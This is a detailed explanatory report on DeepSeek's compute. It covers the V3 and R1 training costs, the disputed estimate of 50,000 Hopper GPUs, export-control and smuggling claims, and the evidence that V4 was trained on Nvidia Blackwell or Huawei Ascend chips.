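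DeepSeek changed both the model and the software to fit the hardware. The model chooses each token's eight experts from at most four servers. If several of those experts are on one server, the token crosses the slower network between servers once, and NVLink passes it to the other GPUs there. A token therefore makes at most four crossings instead of up to eight. A scheduling method called DualPipe avoids most of the remaining delay by having each GPU compute on one batch of text while it exchanges data for another.

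The workaround used up to 20 of the 132 processor cores on each H800 for communication, which left them unavailable for training. GPUs also spent about 10% of each step waiting for work to reach them through the pipeline, according to Zhao and colleagues' timings.

Using an 8-bit number format called FP8 helped with both speed and traffic. It halves the data that GPUs send when they pass tokens to the experts, although the results come back in 16-bit form. But the H800 rounds off its running totals during 8-bit multiplication, which led to errors of nearly 2% in one of DeepSeek's tests. To improve accuracy, the engineers gave every small group of numbers its own scaling factor and moved the running totals into a 32-bit format after every 128 elements. In trials on two smaller models, training in FP8 then came within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

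DeepSeek designed the multi-plane network so that the cluster could grow at lower cost. With 64-port switches, a two-layer network can connect at most 2,048 devices. DeepSeek built eight such networks side by side and connected the first GPU in every server to the first network, the second GPU to the second, and so on. Together the eight can link 16,384 GPUs without a third layer of switches, at an estimated $4,390 per connection instead of $7,500. Storage traffic has its own network, whereas on Fire-Flyer 2 it shared cables with the GPUs. Zhao and colleagues found that V3 trained at nearly the same speed on this design as on a conventional single network, with a 0.1% difference in tokens per day.

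The engineers filled only about an eighth of this capacity. They attribute this to "policy and regulatory constraints", which left "just over two thousand GPUs" in the network. That supports the V3 figure, because it means the training run used almost the entire cluster, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek had elsewhere.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis report, that DeepSeek had deliberately left the hardware and hours out of its January 2025 paper on R1 because the true number would show that it had more GPUs than people believed. On 17 September 2025 Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), with the training cost in a supplement. CTV News reported in *China's DeepSeek says its hit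 AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* that this was the first estimate of R1's cost DeepSeek had released. DeepSeek's expanded preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), contains the same breakdown.

| Item | GPUs and time | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 H800s for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers | not stated | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 H800s for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
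| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero was a first version trained by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, a program checked whether the results were correct, and training made the successful kinds of answer more likely. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek then trained R1 in several stages, alternating between reinforcement learning and learning from selected examples.

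Press reports sometimes treated the two models as one. Business Today's *DeepSeek says it trained AI for just US$294,000, shaking up global tech* (2025) attributes the whole $294,000 to 512 chips running for 80 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would have cost only about $82,000.

The total is small compared with V3's but plausible for this kind of training. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek does not give their average length, but the maths examples it later collected for R1 average about 6,000 tokens. At that length, R1-Zero would have trained on about 32 billion tokens, roughly 0.2% of V3's pre-training text. It used 3.8% as many GPU-hours, or about 17 times as much GPU time per token, as expected when the model has to write each answer token by token before it can learn from it. MiniMax has reported similar figures for its M1 model,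 whose reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s, or about 258,000 GPU-hours, and cost $0.53 million.

DeepSeek also acknowledged using A100s for preparatory experiments with a smaller model of 30 billion parameters. It did not name the cluster, though it was probably Fire-Flyer 2. The $294,000 excludes these experiments because the table covers only H800 hours. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia confirmed it had delivered the H800s before the export restrictions took effect. Nvidia would know, but it also has an interest in showing that its sales were legal.

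R1's cost comes on top of V3's because DeepSeek started R1's training from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had been through pre-training but not post-training. Reinforcement learning adjusted a model that could already write, calculate and program, so a developer without a model like V3 could not have produced R1 for $294,000. The two totals add up to about 2.94 million GPU-hours and $5.87 million, of which R1 accounts for 5%.

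### What final-run figures leave out

The two totals cover the final training of V3, R1-Zero and R1 and the creation of some example answers. Developing the models took considerably more compute. DeepSeek has not published a figure for the rest, but its papers contain enough detail to give a rough idea of the scale.

Ablation experiments are the clearest case. Before using FP8 for V3, the researchers tested it for about a trillion tokens on two smaller models, the larger of which resembled the earlier DeepSeek-V2. V2 needs 155 billion operations per token, compared with V3's 250 billion. V3 took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, so at the same efficiency each test run on the larger model would have taken about 110,000. Comparing FP8 with 16-bit numbers needed one run in each format, so testing this one design choice would have taken about 220,000 GPU-hours, equal to 8% of V3's published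 total. Patel and colleagues note that a memory-saving form of attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2, took several months to develop.

DeepSeek doesn't publish how much computing power its failed attempts used. It says V3's final training went smoothly, but that doesn't show how many earlier attempts it abandoned. The January 2025 paper on R1 describes two methods that did not work: scoring each step of the model's reasoning, and searching among partial answers as game-playing programs do. The expanded preprint also reports that early reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gains. Neither version gives the GPU-hours for these attempts.

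V3's post-training also used data from a model in the R1 series, which must therefore have existed in some form before V3 was finished. V3's cost table does not include that model's training. While developing R1, DeepSeek used V3 to judge answers and help rank pairs of them for training. R1's cost table has no separate line for this, for the reward models that DeepSeek trained to score helpfulness and safety, or for the six smaller models it trained on R1's answers.

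Staff costs are missing too. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had about 150 employees in January 2025 and mentioned unconfirmed reports of pay above $1.3 million for promising candidates.

V3's published $5.6 million covers only 57 days, but a lab pays for a cluster all year. At $2 an hour, renting 2,048 GPUs costs about $36 million a year. Buying them at the price per GPU that High-Flyer paid for Fire-Flyer 2 would have cost roughly $28 million, and V3's H800s were newer and more expensive than the A100s in that cluster.

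### Was the "$6 million model" a false claim?

Many news reports in January 2025 presented the $5.576 million as the cost of building V3, and some compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on AI. Patel and colleagues objected that this was like mistaking the price of one part for the price of the whole product. They were right about the headlines, because the figure estimates only the final training run at rental prices. It excludes the research that made the run possible and can't be compared with a company's total investment.

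They also described the $6 million as the cost of the pre-training run alone. That is slightly off, because DeepSeek's total includes two later stages, though pre-training accounts for 96% of it. Their criticism is about what the figure covers. They offer no evidence that V3 used more GPU-hours than DeepSeek reported, and DeepSeek had listed the main exclusions right after the total.

A like-for-like comparison still favours DeepSeek, but by much less than the headlines implied. Patel and colleagues put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at tens of millions of dollars, which would make V3 several times cheaper. Some of that advantage comes from timing. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of four each year. V3 appeared seven months after GPT-4o, the OpenAI model many people compared it to, and at that rate the cost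 would have roughly halved.

The Decoder reports that estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. These don't contradict DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million if they include research, salaries or hardware purchases. To show that DeepSeek's figure was false, a critic would need evidence that the company used more GPUs, other chips or far more text than it reported. The argument that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1 to hide its computing power is not such evidence, and the number the company eventually published was 512 GPUs, a quarter of the V3 cluster. Patel and colleagues also believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper GPUs, but even if they were right, V3 could still have been trained on 2,048 of them, or about 4%.

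## Does DeepSeek hold 50,000 Hopper GPUs?

No public evidence shows that DeepSeek holds 50,000 Hopper GPUs, and the best-known version of the claim, that it has 50,000 H100s, is almost certainly wrong. The number comes from Dylan Patel, head of the consultancy SemiAnalysis, who was counting all Hopper GPUs, including the slower ones made for China. American executives then repeated it as a count of H100s. The fleet SemiAnalysis describes would have about half the computing speed of 50,000 H100s, and independent evidence confirms only a small part of that fleet.

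### How Hopper GPUs became H100s

In November 2024, a month before DeepSeek released V3, Patel wrote on X that the company had "over 50k Hopper GPUs". Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, guessed that the later claims came from this post.

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, made the number famous when he spoke to CNBC the month R1 came out. Zafar's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs* quotes him as saying that his "understanding is that DeepSeek has about fifty thousand H100s". Wang added that the company could not talk about them because of the export controls. That explanation makes sense only if the chips were H100s, since Nvidia had sold H800s and H20s to China legally. He also expected the controls to limit Chinese labs from then on. Asia Times points out that he offered no evidence. Elon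 Musk, whose company xAI competes with DeepSeek, replied "Obviously" on X, according to Sherwood News, but added no information.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had also spoken of 50,000 H100s in interviews. He corrected this in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from late January 2025, writing that DeepSeek had reportedly obtained 50,000 Hopper chips but that "we can't be certain it is true". A footnote explains that he had assumed "Hopper" meant the H100, when the reports described a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. He credits the mix to SemiAnalysis, so his essay is not an independent source for the number.

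In the essay, Amodei reasoned that any H100s must have been smuggled, that the H800s had probably shipped before the October 2023 ban, and that the H20s were legal at the time. He took the mix as a sign that the controls were working, because otherwise DeepSeek would have bought only H100s. He was campaigning for stricter controls, and 50,000 smuggled H100s would have been a more alarming example, so he had little to gain from saying the fleet was mixed.

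### What SemiAnalysis estimated

On 31 January 2025 Patel and colleagues published the fullest version of the estimate. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper GPUs, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and that it had ordered many more H20s. By their account, DeepSeek never had a single cluster of 50,000, because it shared the chips with High-Flyer and the two companies kept them in more than one place and used them for trading, research, training and inference.

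In the breakdown that heise online reproduces, the remaining 30,000 are H20s. The breakdown also lists High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, which is why some accounts give a total of 60,000. It is less clear whether the H20s had arrived, because Patel and colleagues mention them in the text only as orders, while heise online counts them among the chips DeepSeek could already use. If none had arrived, the Hopper total would have been 20,000.

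Patel and colleagues base the estimate on their Accelerator Model, which they sell to clients, and refer readers to it for the details. Gregory Allen directs the AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In his testimony *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive* (2025), he told a House subcommittee that SemiAnalysis was citing anonymous industry sources. Outsiders therefore can't tell which numbers come from someone who saw an order and which come from an assumption about DeepSeek's share of Nvidia's sales. The figures are round, which suggests they are estimates rather than counts.

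The fleet's total in H100-equivalents depends heavily on its mix of chips. An H800 counts as one H100 and an H20 as about 0.15 of one, although the H20 reads its memory faster than an H100 does.

| Chip | Number in the estimate | H100-equivalents | Combined memory speed (million GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 34 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 34 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | 120 |
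| All Hopper GPUs | 50,000 | 24,500 | 188 |
| Wang's version: H100s only | 50,000 | 50,000 | 170 |

The 30,000 H20s are 60% of the chips but supply 18% of the computing speed. For pre-training, the fleet SemiAnalysis estimates is equivalent to about half of Wang's. For inference, which often depends on memory speed, it would be at least as good. The A100s would add about 3,000 H100-equivalents.

Amodei wrote that his correction "doesn't change the situation much", which is true of the chip count but not of the computing speed. He had estimated that DeepSeek's fleet was a third to a half the size of Colossus, xAI's cluster. Sherwood News reports that Colossus has 100,000 H100s, so by computing speed DeepSeek's fleet would have been about a quarter as large.

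Patel and colleagues put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. The server cost averages $27,000 per GPU for 60,000 GPUs, which is reasonable for a mix of old, cheap and smuggled chips. The operating cost must cover several years, and probably buildings and maintenance as well, because electricity alone would cost only about $30 million a year. That assumes the whole fleet draws roughly 50 megawatts, based on typical power ratings, at half a yuan per kilowatt-hour. Patel and colleagues were "confident" only that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on hardware over the company's history, less than a third of their central estimate.

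### Could DeepSeek have bought that many?

Supply was no obstacle for the H800s. Nvidia sold them for nearly seven months before the United States blocked them, according to *The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Allen gives the period as a year because he includes the A800, a similarly restricted version of the A100 that came first. In that year, Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China. At an assumed $30,000 each, 10,000 H800s would have cost $300 million, about 3% of that. High-Flyer already had experience of buying GPUs by the thousand, and it announced DeepSeek in the middle of the window. It could therefore have bought 10,000 H800s without attracting attention, though none of this shows that it did.

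H100s were harder to get because Nvidia could never legally sell them in China. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him that big operations were under way by early 2024. That summer, he testified, journalists at The Information interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each of which had evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. If smuggled chips cost $30,000 to $40,000 each, the $800 million total would have bought 20,000 to 27,000. DeepSeek's supposed 10,000 would be 38% to 50% of that, which is a lot for one customer, although these networks may have sold more than they showed the journalists, and there were probably other networks.

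Delivery time was a bigger constraint on the H20s than supply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Nvidia had made over a million H20s in nine months, so 30,000 would have been about 3% of production. But any still on order in January 2025 had less than three months to arrive before the United States stopped their export in April, so some of the H20s in the SemiAnalysis estimate may never have reached DeepSeek.

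DeepSeek's known funding is a reason to doubt the higher figures. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in its April 2025 report *DeepSeek Unmasked* that High-Flyer gave DeepSeek $420 million in initial funding, citing a Chinese newspaper report of a self-funded investment of 3 billion yuan. At the average cost implied by SemiAnalysis, $420 million would buy about 15,000 GPUs with their servers and leave nothing for salaries. High-Flyer could have added more later, but most of the 100 billion yuan (roughly $14 billion) it managed at its peak would have been clients' money. To spend $1.6 billion, more than a tenth of that total, on chips by January 2025, High-Flyer would have needed exceptional trading profits or credit, and no public filing shows either.

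### What DeepSeek's own behaviour suggests

According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek boasted in job advertisements of access to "10,000s GPUs with no usage limitations". The 10,000 A100s and a few thousand H800s would nearly justify that claim, so the advertisements are as consistent with a fleet of 15,000 GPUs as with one of 60,000.

Thompson argued from V3's design that DeepSeek did not have H100s. To reserve some of each H800's processor cores for communication, the engineers had to program the chips in PTX, a language close to the machine's own instructions. Thompson thought this much effort only made sense for a company restricted to H800s, and that with H100s DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and done much less optimisation. He describes the H800's weakness as limited memory bandwidth when it was the slower links between chips, but his argument doesn't depend on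 that detail.

Allen accepted this as strong evidence that DeepSeek used many H800s and that a model like V3 can be trained on them alone. He did not think it ruled out H100s elsewhere in the fleet, and he pointed out that mentioning them would have meant confessing to an illegal purchase. Smuggled chips often arrive in small batches, which are hard to combine into one cluster but can be used for experiments or inference. The design is evidence against DeepSeek having a large number of H100s in one place. At V3's efficiency, 20,000 H800s and H100s on a single network could have finished its pre-training in under six days. A lab with a cluster like that would probably have trained a much bigger model.

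The best evidence on DeepSeek's inference fleet comes from the company's own *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (March 2025). It reports that in the 24 hours to noon on 28 February, DeepSeek served V3 and R1 entirely on H800s, using an average of about 227 servers and a peak of 278. Each server held eight GPUs, which makes about 1,800 GPUs on average and 2,224 at the peak. DeepSeek wrote that it used all its servers for inference in the daytime and moved some to research and training at night.

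Taken literally, "all nodes" would mean that DeepSeek had only about 2,200 H800s, close to the 2,048 in the V3 cluster. The phrase may cover only the servers set aside for this service, and other H800s could have been training new models meanwhile. But these figures are hard to reconcile with 30,000 H20s already in use. The H20 suits inference better than training, and DeepSeek had just become one of the most popular AI services in the world. If it had that many H20s, it would have had good reason to serve users on them and keep its H800s for training.

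Demand did exceed DeepSeek's capacity that month. In early February 2025 the company stopped letting developers add credit to their accounts, citing a shortage of server resources, and resumed about three weeks later. In December 2025 its paper on V3.2 attributed the model's weaker world knowledge, compared with the best American models, to a smaller computing budget. These complaints are weak evidence of how many chips DeepSeek has, because any company with a popular product can run short. DeepSeek also has a political interest in appearing short of chips, since American investigators are less likely to target a company that seems to be thriving without American hardware. The same caution applies to founder Liang Wenfeng's 2024 remark that the embargo on high-end chips was the company's real problem. Liang has publicly confirmed the A100s but not any number of Hopper GPUs.

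### What Washington, Singapore and Nvidia said in 2025

American politicians took up the estimate quickly. Asia Times reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said DeepSeek could build its models "dirt cheap" by buying many Nvidia chips and stealing data from Meta's open platform. The article reports no evidence for the claim about the chips. In April, the House committee wrote that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, with thousands more H20s on order, and listed the same four numbers as SemiAnalysis. The committee had subpoena powers and records that other researchers lacked, but its endnotes cite only the SemiAnalysis report for the four numbers.

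The wording also became stronger as it spread. SemiAnalysis had written that DeepSeek had "access" to the chips. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), said that DeepSeek was "reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". The estimate covered a whole fleet, part of which was used for trading shares, but the press release presented it as the hardware used to develop a model.

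The committee also wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently restricted" from export to China. That could cover the 30,000 A100s, H800s and H100s on its list. But the A100s and H800s were legal when Nvidia first sold them. Only the 10,000 H100s could never have been bought legally in China, and there is less public evidence for them than for any other chips on the list.

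In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud. The committee described the case as one about illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, which carries a Reuters report from June, more cautiously describes a fraud case that Singaporean media had linked to the movement of chips to DeepSeek. The headline of a Reuters story that the committee cites was similarly cautious. The charges are therefore evidence of a smuggling route, but they don't establish that DeepSeek was the customer or how many chips it received.

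The committee also found it suspicious that a large share of Nvidia's revenue came from Singapore when chips shipped there made up less than 2% of revenue. Nvidia replied that the revenue figure reflects billing addresses, often those of American customers' subsidiaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China*. It said the products go to places such as the United States and Taiwan, not China. That explains the gap without any smuggling, but it doesn't rule out that buyers sent chips on to China afterwards. To find out, the committee asked Nvidia to identify customers in 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025). Five hundred chips fill about 63 servers, so smaller purchases made through shell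 companies would have escaped the request.

In June a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s. The official said DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls, but would not say whether it had succeeded. The official also said DeepSeek was seeking remote access to American chips in data centres there, which was generally regarded as legal at the time. "Access" could therefore include rented chips that never entered China, and "large volumes" does not specify a number.

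Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s that it obtained after the American ban, but far fewer than 50,000. Reuters could not verify the number. This is the best evidence against Wang's claim, because these sources rejected his figure even though they supported the allegation that DeepSeek had banned chips. Their account is compatible with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 10,000 H100s, but also with a few hundred.

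Nvidia contradicted them, saying "DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". Nvidia knows which chips it sold and to whom, but it may not know what a customer later bought from a smuggler. Its statement is most convincing for V3 and R1, where it matches DeepSeek's own papers.

In a January 2026 letter to Lutnick, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, quoted internal Nvidia records in which staff reported that V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). He presented this as the result of Nvidia's technical help. But the figure and the records' explanation for it, "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", both appear in DeepSeek's V3 paper, so Nvidia's staff were probably quoting the paper rather than reporting an independent measurement. The letter does not give the number of chips DeepSeek had or mention H100s.

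### A range for each type of chip

The ranges below are for early 2025, when the dispute began. They cover chips that DeepSeek or High-Flyer owned or could use.

| Chip | Plausible range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 10,000 bought | High for the purchase, low for how many were still running |
| H800 | 2,200 to 10,000 | High for the lower figure, low for the upper |
| H100 | From very few to 10,000 | Moderate that there were some, low for any number |
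| H20 | From none to 30,000 | Low |

The lower figure for H800s comes from DeepSeek's inference statistics. It could be too low, because DeepSeek was presumably also training models while it served millions of users at the end of February, although it could have done some of the training on its A100s. Only SemiAnalysis supports the upper figure, but it is plausible because the chips were legal and High-Flyer could afford them. Several thousand is more likely than 2,200.

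A government official, a consultancy and three unnamed sources all say that DeepSeek had some H100s, while Nvidia's denial mainly concerns the chips DeepSeek used for its published models. These accounts may not be independent, because officials and industry sources also read SemiAnalysis. The 10,000 H100s in the SemiAnalysis estimate supply two-fifths of its total computing speed, more than all the H20s, so the total depends heavily on this uncertain number.

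The H20 figure is the weakest because it may count orders as deliveries. IFP writes that the vast majority of the chips behind V3 and R1 were H800s and H20s, which supports the idea that DeepSeek had some H20s. But DeepSeek reports only H800s for training those models and for serving them at the end of February.

The total reaches 50,000 Hopper GPUs only if all three types are at the top of their ranges. If all three are at the bottom, the total is about 2,200. Any Blackwell chips would be additional. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) describes an American official's allegation in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained a later model on Blackwell chips.

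## What has DeepSeek trained on since, and what is it building?

DeepSeek probably trained at least part of V4, its next generation of models, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, despite the American ban. The company has never named the hardware. An American official told Reuters that DeepSeek used Blackwells and probably kept them in China, while Huawei says its Ascend chips were used for part of the smaller V4 model's training. DeepSeek is also reportedly building a data centre in Inner Mongolia for at least 160,000 Ascend chips, where it plans to run models rather than train them.

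### The failed attempt to train on Ascend

The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to switch from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascend after R1 came out that January. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, which the press called R2, on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office to help, but the newspaper's sources said DeepSeek never managed a successful training run. It returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept working with Huawei on inference. One source said the training problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed a planned launch in May.

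The Financial Times listed unstable chips, slow links between them and weak software as the usual complaints about Chinese accelerators. All three do more harm in training than in inference. A training run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, so one failed chip can stop all of them, whereas a failure during inference affects only the small group of chips serving the same users. Arithmetic speed was probably not the obstacle, since on paper about 2,560 of Huawei's 910C chips compute as fast as the 2,048 H800s that trained V3.

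Another Financial Times source attributed the delay to labelling the training data, which took longer than expected. CNews' *Невзирая на санкции и запреты* (2026) cites reports from June 2025 that a shortage of Nvidia chips had held R2 up. The shortage and the Ascend story could both be true, because a lab that gives up on Ascend needs Nvidia chips instead. CNews also repeats a rumour that R2 had reached 512 petaflops on 16-bit numbers. That can only be the speed of a cluster, not of a model, and it equals about 512 H100s, a quarter of the V3 cluster.

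These accounts all come from unnamed sources, but DeepSeek's later releases are consistent with them. V3.2, from December 2025, is the same size as V3. DeepSeek did not publish a larger model until April 2026, 16 months after V3.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

V4 comes in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is three to six months behind the best American models.

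DeepSeek published the type and number of chips, the GPU-hours and an estimated cost for V3. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives none of these details. The report mentions both Nvidia and Huawei hardware in a passage about one piece of software, which some headlines turned into a claim that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Huawei chips.

The software speeds up the mixture-of-experts layers by splitting the experts into small groups. While a chip computes for one group, it receives the tokens for the next group and sends off the results of the previous one, so it rarely has to wait. Xu and colleagues say they validated this method on Nvidia GPUs and Ascend NPUs. It was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as their comparison software for ordinary inference, and up to 1.96 times as fast for tasks that need quick responses, such as reinforcement-learning rollouts, in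 which a model writes the answers it will later learn from.

The test shows that part of DeepSeek's software works on Ascend. The reported gains are for inference and rollouts, so they don't show that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Ascend chips. The version DeepSeek published runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

The rest of the report reads as if the engineers worked mainly with Nvidia hardware. They refer to "our GPU cluster", describe their programs in terms of Nvidia's processor cores and check them bit for bit against versions written by hand in CUDA. This is weak evidence, since engineers may call any accelerator a GPU, but Xu and colleagues call Huawei's chips NPUs.

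Some design choices suit chips newer than the H800. V3 sent each token to experts on at most four servers, and V4 drops that limit. The change makes sense on a GB200 or GB300 system, where NVLink joins 72 GPUs in one rack, but Huawei also sells large groups of closely linked chips.

Xu and colleagues also calculated how fast the links need to be. For each token that goes to an expert, the chips perform 6hd operations and move 3h bytes, where h is the number of values that represent the token and d is the width of the expert. Dividing one by the other gives 2d, which for V4-Pro is 6,144 operations per byte. Each gigabyte per second of link speed is therefore enough for about 6.1 trillion operations a second. Applying this to the peak 8-bit speeds of three chips gives:

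| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | Link speed needed in each direction | Link speed available in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 2,000 | 330 GB/s | 200 GB/s within a server, 50 GB/s between servers |
| B300 | about 5,000 | 810 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 160 GB/s | about 1,000 GB/s |

At full speed, an H800 would have to wait for data, but the other two would not. V3's training, however, used less than a fifth of the H800's 8-bit peak, and at that rate the links come much closer to keeping up. V4 was therefore awkward but not impossible to train on H800s.

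### Did V4 need newer chips?

DeepSeek says it trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. The same formula as for V3 gives:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about three times as much as for V3. The table converts it into H800-hours, assuming each chip would have worked as efficiently as in V3's pre-training.

| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
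| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| H800-hours | 2.7 million (reported) | 2.0 million | 7.9 million |
| Days on 2,048 H800s | 54 | 41 | 160 |
| Days on 10,000 H800s | 11 | 8 | 33 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $5.3 million | $4.0 million | $15.7 million |

Pre-training V4-Pro would have taken about a month on 10,000 H800s, the number SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek had. Even the cluster that trained V3 could have done it in a little over five months, and DeepSeek had 16 months between the two releases. The computation required therefore doesn't prove that DeepSeek needed Blackwells, or any chips beyond those it could have bought legally in 2023.

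The estimate is probably too low because V4's training went less smoothly than V3's. Xu and colleagues report sudden jumps in the model's error, after which they had to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat some of the work. They controlled the jumps with a technique that made training about 20% slower, but they used it only for a while after each jump. Other design changes added smaller overheads, and the formula leaves out most of the attention calculations, which matter more for a model that can read a million tokens at once.

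The table also excludes post-training, which was much more elaborate than for V3. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, for example in mathematics and coding, and then had a single model learn from all of them. To practise tasks such as programming, the models worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments where they could run code. One of DeepSeek's systems handles hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. Sandboxes run largely on ordinary processors, but the model using them needs accelerators the whole time.

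DeepSeek also needed chips to serve its users. According to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026), the company says a shortage of high-end computing power limits how many requests V4-Pro can handle. Without newer chips, a lab in that position would have to choose between serving customers and tying up its whole H800 fleet for a month.

Unemployment Labs estimates that DeepSeek would have needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells to train V4-Pro over two to three months, and 1,000 to 1,500 to train V4-Flash over six to eight weeks. The possible ranges are much wider, at 750 to 6,000 and 250 to 4,500. The same formula with the B300's speed gives only about 1,400 to 2,100 chips for V4-Pro, so the best estimate may be a little high. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* notes that the researchers aren't confident in their estimates. At their assumed price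 of about $70,000 per GPU, 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells would cost $140 million to $175 million.

### Blackwells or Ascends?

In December 2025, before V4 came out, the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells to develop its next model. It said the smugglers had installed servers in data centres outside China, then taken them apart and shipped the parts into the country. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such decoy data centres, called the idea far-fetched and said it followed up every tip. Reuters then reported that Nvidia planned to add location tracking to its chips, according to The Insider's *Китайский стартап DeepSeek обучил новую ИИ-модель* (2026).

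On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia Blackwell chips, which were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, but expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. Nvidia declined to comment, DeepSeek did not respond, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said she was not aware of the circumstances.

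The official did not name the model but said DeepSeek could release it as early as the following week. DeepSeek's next major release, V4, came two months later, so the official was probably talking about V4, though perhaps an early version of it.

Huawei's claim that Ascend chips did part of V4-Flash's training is consistent with this, because "part" could mean a share of the pre-training, or the rollouts or other work in post-training, where DeepSeek's software had already shown gains on Ascend. Huawei has an interest in presenting its chips as good enough for training, and American officials have an interest in showing that China still depends on Nvidia.

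The strongest evidence comes from V4's weights, which Will DePue of Unemployment Labs, a former OpenAI researcher, searched for traces of the chip that generated their starting values. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example of how the chip's layout shows up in the weights. If 48 parallel workers generate the values, the first one fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, it fills positions 1, 41 and 81. The clearest traces are in the weights for reserved symbols, which can keep their starting values because those symbols never occur in the training text.

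DePue found that DeepSeek had used the same seed for V3 and V4-Flash, and he tested that seed on two physical chips. An H100 reproduced the surviving values in V3, and a B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of weights he had selected from V4-Flash. Neither chip reproduced the other model's values, and the values no longer matched when he changed the seed by one. If DeepSeek tried to remove the signs of American hardware, it left these in place.

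The evidence for V4-Pro is weaker. Its values match the layout of a GB200 or GB300, but DePue did not report a test on a physical chip for this model. AMD's MI300X can produce the same layout if about half of its processing units are switched off. DePue rules this out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for V4-Pro. The MI300X would also need an American export licence.

Outsiders have checked only part of the analysis. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the results, but he doesn't name them, and both companies compete with DeepSeek. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* cites a review from 14 November 2026 that found the public code did not yet include the data for V4-Pro. By then, no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical GPUs.

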